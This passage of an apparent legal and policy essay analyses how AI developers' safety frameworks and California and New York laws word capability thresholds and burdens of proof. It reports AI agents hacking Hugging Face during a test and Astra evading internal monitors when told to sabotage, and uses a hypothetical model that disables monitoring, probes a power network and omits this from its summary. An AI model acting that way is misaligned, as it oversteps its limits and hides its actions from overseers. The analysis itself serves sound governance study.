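That version took effect one week before 15 July, the date Anthropic's next Risk Report covered. In the public version of the report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

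METR had access to the private version. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

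The wording determines whether an estimate of 1.97 triggers a duty. The estimate would not trigger a duty that applies only once the factor has been shown to exceed 2, but it plainly would if the duty applies unless the company is "sufficiently far" from 2. Had Anthropic combined its 2024 wording with its 2026 threshold, the resulting duties would have applied by July.

Anthropic's answer changed within weeks. On 2 November, in a filing for its planned share sale, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from the same policy and METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current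 ones. The system card for its newest model, dated 9 November, had stated that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about a trend. Zinner sees a good reason to allow forecasts, because by the time a faster trend shows up in test scores, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen, and the filing did not identify the future models or give the expected acceleration.

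The finding made an outside review compulsory for any Risk Report that covers such models and omits important information, but it did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic also plans, at this threshold, to log all critical AI development, have AI search the logs for threats, and attempt unusually ambitious security research. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up. Version 3.4 allows such a pause but does not require it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the company's new steps as voluntary and unilateral in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

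### Who should pay for doubt

The best argument for rule-out wording is that it puts the burden of uncertainty on the party that can reduce it, usually the developer. Under a rule that requires proof of danger, a developer benefits from running a trial with ten people in each group, because a trial that small can rarely prove anything. Under a rule-out test, a developer that ran the same trial would still have to apply the safeguards. The wording also gives developers a reason to prepare safeguards early. Even in the 2026 rewrite of its policy, Anthropic counted the pressure to get safeguards ready as one of the policy's past successes.

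Developers can reduce only some of the uncertainty, however. The laboratory trial was a serious attempt, but Anthropic says that more powerful models are available before such studies end. As models improve, they also pass the quick tests that earlier models failed, and those failures were the evidence that the earlier models were safe. Developers then cannot rule out the risk for any new frontier model, so a rule-out test covers all of them.

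This is less damaging than it sounds, because nobody should be able to show that a model near a threshold is far from it, and the safeguards are supposed to apply to such a model. Applying them to Opus 4 did little harm, since Anthropic could still sell the model. The wording fails when the developer cannot perform the duty. For models that dramatically accelerate research, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to withstand the most capable states, but it does not promise to achieve that alone. If a company must stop work unless it finds that its models have not reached the threshold, it has a strong reason to find that they haven't, and it may accept a survey of 16 colleagues as sufficient evidence.

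The other objection is that a company can move a threshold as its models approach it, and the dates give this some support. In March 2025, less than two months before activating ASL-3, Anthropic dropped a 2023 promise to define each new safety level before reaching the one below. It also narrowed the security standard just before releasing Opus 4, and replaced the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after saying that the threshold was hard to rule out.

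Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to change as it learned, and that it publishes every version with its reasons. The board must approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic described the April 2026 revision as mostly clarification, and wrote in July that the research threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement but had "proven difficult to operationalize". The strongest evidence in Anthropic's favour is that it declared the threshold met only four months after rewording it. A company that edited thresholds purely to avoid them would not have done that, although by then the consequences of meeting this one were much lighter for Anthropic than a halt would have been.

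Outsiders can test these replies only in part. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but the company best able to reduce the uncertainty can then also keep the public from seeing how much remains. A law that used rule-out wording could require the developer to show the evidence to an evaluator the developer does not choose. It could also apply any change to a threshold only to models whose training begins after the change, so that nobody could adjust a threshold to fit a finished model.

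## OpenAI's precautionary ratings and Google's early warnings

Anthropic's 2025 policy specified what would happen if the company could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI promises safeguards for models that "reach" a threshold, but has several times applied them without being sure that the model had reached one. Google relies more on advance warning, using a lower alert threshold that a model should reach before it becomes dangerous.

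### High and Critical capability

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. When OpenAI introduced this version, it explained that a model at the High level could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while one at the Critical level could create "unprecedented new pathways". Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

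In biology, a model is High if it can give novices with some technical background meaningful help in making a known weapon. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

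OpenAI does not release a model it rates High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model it rates Critical, it must also do so during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The added duty makes sense because a model that can break into well-defended systems could do damage from inside the company's own network.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs, and senior management decides. The group looks at automated tests, for which OpenAI sets indicative scores in advance, and at closer studies by experts. A high score prompts a judgement but does not replace it. OpenAI gives no percentage for how sure the group must be.

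OpenAI's general descriptions use "could" for the possible consequences of a capability, but the thresholds themselves concern what a model *can* do. Read literally, the thresholds use proof-of-danger wording, because they require nothing of OpenAI until somebody finds that the model has the capability.

### Treated as High

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High even though it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The model, released in July 2025, could browse the web and carry out tasks by itself. OpenAI turned on the safeguards for the High rating, including automated monitors that looked for dangerous biology requests. These were ready partly because OpenAI had prepared for this. In June, when its models were approaching the threshold, it had set out plans for stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the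 next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI did the same in cybersecurity the following February. It had judged an earlier coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, "very capable" in cybersecurity but short of High. For its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI again reported no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold, but treated it as High. The safeguards included automated monitoring and a scheme that limited advanced capabilities to trusted users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful and called it the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, as Fortune (2026) reported.

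Altman described a finding about the model, while the company's official version describes a decision about safeguards. The official version is also vague, because a company can lack definitive evidence whether it thinks a capability is 10 percent likely or 90 percent likely. OpenAI has not stated the lowest probability at which it would take the precaution, so outsiders cannot predict when it will do so again or tell whether it should have done so sooner.

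A precautionary rating can also hide changes in the evidence. In February 2026, more than six months after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was still "treating" its recent models as High in biology. The public could tell which safeguards applied but not whether the models had become more dangerous. Readers had the same difficulty in 1951, when American analysts repeated the phrase "serious possibility".

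The precaution was still sensible, as Anthropic's was with Claude Opus 4, because monitoring a narrow range of dangerous requests costs little.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The allegation mattered legally because California's SB 53, in force since that January, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

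The argument was over a passage about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. The Midas Project said that GPT-5.3-Codex had triggered the High threshold and that OpenAI did not appear to have implemented these safeguards before releasing it.

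OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the passage, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had included this explanation in the safety report it published with the model.

According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's own rating was enough to meet the trigger. OpenAI reads the trigger as also requiring long-range autonomy, so its defence depends both on that reading being correct and on the model lacking such autonomy.

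OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the safeguards. A model that can write an attack but loses track of its work after a few minutes is unlikely to carry out a secret plan, so concern about misalignment gives little reason to guard against hacking skill without autonomy.

But the second condition, long-range autonomy, also needs a standard of proof. In the April 2025 update, OpenAI listed it among the capabilities for which it was still developing threat models and advanced tests. If those tests were still immature in February 2026, nobody could have been very sure that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the ability. OpenAI treated doubt about the model's cyber capability as a reason to apply safeguards. To be equally cautious about autonomy, it would have had to apply the misalignment safeguards unless it had good evidence that the model lacked the ability.

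The timing also weakens OpenAI's case, because a clarification carries more weight when a company publishes it before it has a particular model to release. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, since that party could have been clearer. A court would not have to treat a safety framework like a contract, but the same reasoning applies well to a document that the developer alone drafts and interprets.

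The disagreement soon mattered in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI (Fortune, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the models were agents taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the hack.

OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, so the framework's duty to reduce risks during development did not cover the models involved. OpenAI's main duty for High models concerned release, but the harm occurred in a test. A lower standard of proof for Critical would have helped only if those models had a real chance of being Critical. Extending the development duty to High models would have covered them even if they had no such chance.

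### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI reported growing certainty about the cyber capability of its next major model, Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in the model, which was unreleased and had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra "may" meet the Critical threshold. By 1 September, the company believed that Astra met the threshold.

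OpenAI acted before the last stage. In August, it encrypted Astra's weights and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also extended automated monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

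OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. Suppose a month of internal use of Astra costs $100 million, so monitoring adds $20 million. Suppose also that monitoring would prevent an expected $1 billion in harm if the model is Critical. Monitoring is then worthwhile if the probability that the model is Critical is above 2 percent, so OpenAI would have been wrong to wait until it was sure.

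The rating caused only part of the slowdown. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Having just suffered a serious security failure, OpenAI might have acted on "cannot rule out" more readily than it otherwise would.

The evidence for the final rating came from several kinds of test. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark that asks models to exploit known flaws, but OpenAI worried that solutions had leaked into Astra's training data. So it built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating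 system from an ordinary user's account.

These results clearly show that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws, but they are less clear on whether it could do so in "many" critical systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol but no successes in the hardest category.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
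| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The definition allowed a decision either way. A developer that wanted to avoid the rating could have pointed to the last row, but OpenAI considered the evidence as a whole and concluded that Astra met the threshold.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September despite its Critical rating, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities and concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

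That phrase matters as much as the threshold, because it determines when OpenAI has done enough. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards should catch some of the rest. But OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to sabotage a task. OpenAI itself judges whether the remaining risk is "sufficiently" small, and a demanding threshold for safeguards achieves little if the company judges them by a lax standard.

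### The British test

On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provided a stronger demonstration. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated company network. Unlike an easier network that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had beaten in April, it has strong security controls and no route deliberately left open by its designers.

GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model, broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power.

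If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 runs give 95 percent confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is above about 78 percent. A regulator can therefore prove a dangerous capability with a dozen runs when the model clearly has it, but may need hundreds to rule one out.

The result fits the second condition for Critical, a new kind of attack on a hardened target, and the institute says it supports OpenAI's rating of both models. But the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Switching off the safeguards is the right way to measure capability, but it means the result does not show what the public can do with the models. The other two limits matter more for the rating, because a lawyer could argue that an undefended network is not "hardened",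 or that an attack with a head start is not "end-to-end".

These objections would not reassure officials much. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

The larger problem with a trigger that requires such a demonstration is timing. The institute published its result almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's public release. OpenAI's evidence came sooner, but even a rule based on its finding of 1 September would have applied 25 days later than one based on "cannot rule out". During those 25 days, OpenAI was developing and testing the model internally, which is when the extra duties for Critical models should apply.

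### Google's alert thresholds

Google tries to gain time by starting work before a model is dangerous. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2024), proposed testing models often enough to be warned before they reached a "critical capability level". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now sets an alert threshold below each critical level. The alert should go off when a model may reach that level before Google's next full assessment.

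Suppose a score of 80 on some test indicates the critical level, and scores rise by 10 points between assessments. An alert at 70 gives enough warning, because a model that scores 69 will not pass 80 before Google tests again. If progress doubles to 20 points, the same model can reach 89 without first setting off the alert. Google then has to lower the alert threshold or test more often, and its framework provides for both.

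When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level, analyses the risk and prepares a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. These duties are fairly light, so a low threshold suits them. A false alarm takes up some staff time and perhaps leads to some early work on safeguards, but it does not stop a release.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. Google concluded that the model was not at the critical level, but that revisions over the next few months might reach it. Google began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards. Under a strict rule-out test, it might have had to apply the full safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The alert let Google release that model while preparing for a more capable one.

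The design depends on tests that models can partly pass well before they are dangerous. Zero Energy would have been a poor source of alerts for OpenAI, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and its successor succeeded in every completed run. Irregular's easy challenges would have been better, since Sol already solved 14 percent of them.

Google can also respond to an alert by changing the alert threshold, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy. But it leaves Google to decide whether the threshold its own model reached was too low, and an outside evaluator would be better placed to decide that.

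In April 2026, Google added "tracked" levels, which cover significant dangers below the critical levels. Its triggers now use three quite different kinds of wording.

| Trigger | Wording | What it requires | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | A critical level "may be reached" before the next assessment | A forecast | Assess the model and plan a response |
| Tracked level for stealth and awareness of its situation | "cannot rule out" that the model significantly undermines human control | Doubt about safety | Periodic risk assessments |
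| Critical level for accelerating AI research | The model "has been used" to speed up AI development substantially | An effect that has already happened | A detailed case that the risk is acceptable |

The lighter duties have the lower standards, as the formula implies they should. The last trigger may still be too late, because it covers only acceleration that has already happened, while Anthropic's July 2026 threshold also covers acceleration that the company expects.

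Google at first withheld its newest top model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A restricted release is a useful middle course when evidence is uncertain, and Google's framework treats small, private deployments as potentially much less risky than public ones. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the critical and tracked levels separately. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. That finding answers the question in the last row of the table but does not show how soon the answer might change.

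Google's critical level for cyberattacks would also be harder to prove than OpenAI's. It requires the model to give attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A laboratory can show that a model breaks into a network, but expected harm also depends on how many people would try, how well companies would defend themselves and what tools attackers already have. The Zero Energy result is close to direct proof under OpenAI's definition, but it would be only part of the evidence under Google's.

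Even when a model reaches a critical level, Google may consider what other companies have released. If a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google can treat the added risk from its own model as low. This reasoning is sound for a single decision, because blocking one model prevents less harm when attackers can use another. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

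### Ratings and later liability

A developer can apply the same safeguards at release whether it finds that a model has crossed a threshold or decides to treat it "as if" it had. But the finding and the precautionary decision may have different consequences if someone later misuses the model and the victims sue.

| Company's position | Example | What it would help a plaintiff to prove |
|---|---|---|
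| The model is approaching the threshold | Gemini 2.5 Pro | The company foresaw danger from later versions |
| The company will treat the model as having crossed it | GPT-5.3-Codex | The company foresaw that this model might be dangerous |
| The model has crossed it | GPT-6 Astra | The company believed that this model had the capability |

American courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it. In a lawsuit over an attack, OpenAI could hardly deny, after its finding on Astra, that it knew the model could exploit unknown flaws. The parties would instead dispute whether its safeguards were adequate and whether the model contributed to the attack.

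"As if" wording gives a company limited protection against negligence claims. Negligence depends on whether a reasonable company would have guarded against a foreseeable risk, and a risk can be foreseeable without being probable. By treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High, OpenAI showed that it had foreseen the risk by February 2026. A federal rule bars plaintiffs from using safety improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, but it doesn't cover precautions taken before the injury. Those precautions may also help the company as evidence of care.

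A precautionary rating can also create obligations. When OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, it announced that it was activating "the associated safeguards". OpenAI could not easily argue later that, since it had never found the model to be High, it was free to choose among those safeguards. This is why the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about which safeguards are associated with the rating.

The difference matters most when a statute depends on the company's own conclusion. Suppose a law required a developer to notify the government within 15 days of "determining" that a model had reached a dangerous level. OpenAI's September finding on Astra would trigger this duty, but its decisions on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex arguably would not. A developer could then avoid ever having to report by keeping every rating precautionary. A drafter can close this gap by applying the duty when a developer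 "determines that a model has reached the level, or treats it as having done so".

That wording could discourage precaution if each such rating could be used in court as an admission. A legislature could provide that a precautionary rating is not evidence that the model has the capability, but still require the developer to apply every safeguard that goes with the rating. The protection should not cover the test results behind the rating. Otherwise, a company with strong proof of danger could call its decision precautionary and keep that proof out of court.

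## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each chose the wording of their own safety frameworks. California now requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Legislators in these states also wrote their own triggers. The early bills in California and New York would have made developers show that a model was safe, or banned the release of models that were too risky. The enacted laws mostly require developers to disclose what they know.

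A hypothetical incident makes the texts easier to compare. A large developer has its newest model write code overnight on the company's servers. On the morning of day 1, engineers discover that the monitoring system was off for 40 minutes. During that time, a program on one of the servers searched a power company's control network for weaknesses but did no damage. The model's summary of its work omits all of this. Either the model switched off the monitoring system, probed the network and concealed what it had done, or an intruder with a stolen password was responsible, without the model's involvement.

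On day 3, investigators think there is a 40 percent chance that the model did it. On day 10, after the model switches off the monitor in several reruns of the same task, they raise their estimate to 70 percent. On day 20, they recover deleted files that make them almost certain.

### SB 1047 and its amendments

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, initially used rule-out wording. Unless a developer could make a "positive safety determination" about a model above a computing threshold, it had to secure the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyses the March version, in which this determination meant being able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities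 included helping someone cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

After the incident, the developer could hardly have made that determination. A 40 percent chance that the model probes power networks unprompted makes it very hard to rule out that the model could do $500 million of damage, though it does not prove that it could. Even a 3 percent chance might have been too high, because little besides the word "reasonably" indicated that some doubt was acceptable.

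Opponents misrepresented how much confidence the bill demanded, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). The 5 June version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), was more explicit. A developer now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one, which "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Auditors use "reasonable assurance" to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence. The change made clear that a small doubt would not defeat the exemption, but the developer still had the burden of proof.

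Both versions let the developer claim the exemption before training, when there was no model to test. *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains that the developer could instead argue that the planned model would be no more capable than an existing one that was already exempt or plainly harmless. A developer without the exemption could still train the model under the bill's safeguards and test it afterwards to see whether it qualified, so the California Chamber of Commerce exaggerated when it called the arrangement a "catch-22" that prevented companies from training frontier models.

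Later that month, the Assembly's privacy committee removed the exemption. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quotes the Chamber's complaint and gives a second reason for the removal. If models above the computing threshold are inherently risky, the committee reasoned, it makes little sense to exempt some of them completely. *Thoughts on SB 1047* objects that dropping the exemption raised costs without improving safety. That criticism is fair for models clearly weaker than others already in use, but the exemption had also given developers a reason to certify their own models as harmless.

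The committee also strengthened the rule on releases. Under the earlier text, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained, which arguably meant only that they should try. The new text prohibited release if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model could cause or enable a critical harm. To enforce this ban, the attorney general would have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable, so doubt about a model would have favoured the developer, whereas under the exemption it had counted against the developer.

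Developers still had to write a protocol that provided reasonable assurance against producing a model with such a risk. In August, Wiener replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care". *Guide to SB 1047* traces some of the late changes to Anthropic, which had asked for a law focused on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. Reasonable care is the ordinary test for negligence, which depends on what a careful developer would have done. Since a careful developer can still produce a dangerous model, the new duty concerned the company's conduct more than the result. In the invented incident, a court would look at how well the company protected its passwords and how it responded to the 40 percent estimate.

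### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 mainly because of the facts that triggered its obligations, not because of its probability wording. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models according to their cost and computing power, though smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

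The first objection is a sound criticism of computing thresholds, but Newsom still signed SB 53 a year later with the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. SB 53 has no release ban or shutdown requirement, so the developer of a harmless model that meets the threshold has to do some paperwork but does not have to delay the release.

### "Foreseeable", "material" and "unreasonable"

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The full text, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California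 SB 53* (2025), does not define "foreseeable" or "material" or give a percentage for either.

In negligence law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person would have anticipated that general kind of harm. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone and Telegraph Co.* (1983), a man was trapped in a telephone booth when an allegedly drunk driver's car struck it, and he sued the companies responsible for the booth. The California Supreme Court let the case proceed, explaining that foreseeability includes anything likely enough for a thoughtful person to take into account, even if it is not more probable than not.

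"Material" means important enough to matter to a decision, and its best-developed meaning comes from the law on what companies must tell investors. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about merger talks, the US Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. A risk of 50 deaths could therefore be material at a probability far below 1 percent. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the maker of a cold remedy had not told investors about reports that some users lost their sense of smell. The company argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant, but the Court unanimously refused to require statistical significance. On that reasoning, the trial in which nine volunteers succeeded with a model and five without it could reveal a material risk, even though chance might explain the gap.

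A court does not have to apply these meanings to an AI statute, and a developer could argue that "material" was meant to exclude small probabilities. An earlier Illinois General Assembly bill used "foreseeable and non-trivial risk", which sounds easier to meet. Neither "foreseeable" nor "material" implies a probability above 50 percent or any other fixed number.

The release bans use the phrase "unreasonable risk", which also takes into account the burden of precautions. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This is the same as the earlier formula for the right level of certainty when a duty is equally burdensome whether or not the danger is real. Courts seldom do the calculation with actual numbers, and judges usually tell juries only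 to imagine a reasonable person.

Suppose that, if the model did probe the power network, releasing it would bring a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion disaster. On day 3, the expected harm is $40 million (0.4 × 0.01 × $10 billion). It would be unreasonable to release the model without a $5 million monitoring system that would prevent most of this harm, but keeping it off the market at a cost of $500 million would not be worthwhile. At the same probability, a release can therefore be lawful with one safeguard and unlawful without it, a distinction that no single percentage in a statute could make. But this approach creates uncertainty, because the developer and the attorney general may disagree about every number in the calculation.

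### One statute, several levels of certainty

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its most important duties do not depend on a probability. A developer must publish a framework if it has trained a frontier model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The definition of catastrophic risk determines what the framework must discuss. Vague wording does little harm in that definition, since a developer who is unsure whether a risk is material can discuss it anyway. Vague wording matters more in the other parts of the law, which use a range of standards.

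| Question | Wording | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a catastrophic risk? | "foreseeable and material" | A risk worth taking into account |
| Is a model's deception reportable? | "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Evidence that the risk has grown |
| May an employee complain inside the company? | "believes in good faith" | An honest belief |
| May an employee go to the attorney general? | "reasonable cause to believe" | A belief with objective support |
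| Did the complaint contribute to a dismissal? | "preponderance of the evidence" | More likely than not |
| Would the company have dismissed the employee anyway? | "clear and convincing evidence" | High probability |

The whistleblower rules use these levels well. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. On day 3, such an employee who honestly believes the model is to blame can complain through the company's anonymous channel, even if colleagues find the belief unreasonable. To be protected for telling the attorney general, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. The investigators' 40 percent estimate would help to show reasonable cause. The employee would still be protected if investigators later found that an intruder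 had done everything, because the test depends on the evidence available at the time.

If the company dismisses the employee, the standard of proof changes partway through the lawsuit. The employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence that the complaint contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee for legitimate reasons anyway. A judge who is 60 percent sure it would have done so must rule for the employee. The rule makes sense because the company controls most of the evidence about its own motives.

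The threshold for incident reports is much higher. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a manner that "demonstrates" a material increase in catastrophic risk.

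Only the fourth kind could cover the invented incident. On day 3, the company can reasonably argue that a 40 percent chance of deception demonstrates nothing, so it need not report yet. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) notes that this bar is much higher than in earlier drafts of SB 53, and that it reduces the burden on companies but may deprive governments of information they need to prevent later harm.

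A different provision might still bring the incident to the state's attention. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. This duty has no probability threshold, so a summary could mention the missing log even if nobody establishes what happened. But the developer decides how to carry out and summarise the assessment.

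SB 53's emergency rule is poorly drafted for uncertain cases. A developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it "discovers" that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure people. Suppose that on day 3 the power company finds the program still running in its network and fears a blackout at a hospital. The danger to patients is the same whoever planted the program, but if the intruder did, there may have been no critical safety incident, and SB 53 would then require no warning. Other laws might, and a sensible developer would call the power company and the police regardless. The law would work better if the 24-hour duty covered any event that *may* be a critical safety incident and threatens lives.

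SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. On day 3, the company could truthfully announce that an intruder was the more likely explanation. If it announced that an intruder *was* responsible, it would be hiding a 40 percent chance that its own model had attacked a power company, and would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable.

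### When a company's wording becomes law

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so its choice between "cannot rule out" and "has reached" in that framework has legal consequences. The developer in the example must act on day 3 if its framework requires extra security whenever the developer cannot rule out dangerous autonomy, but can wait until day 20 if the framework requires extra security only once the developer has determined that the model is dangerous.

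This gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that adopts rule-out wording exposes itself to penalties that a less cautious competitor avoids, and the law sets no minimum standard to narrow the difference. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The approach does have advantages. Companies know more than the legislature about testing models, a fixed statutory test could soon be out of date, and publication lets outsiders notice when the wording becomes weaker.

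### The two versions of New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, was closer to SB 1047. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek a court order and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

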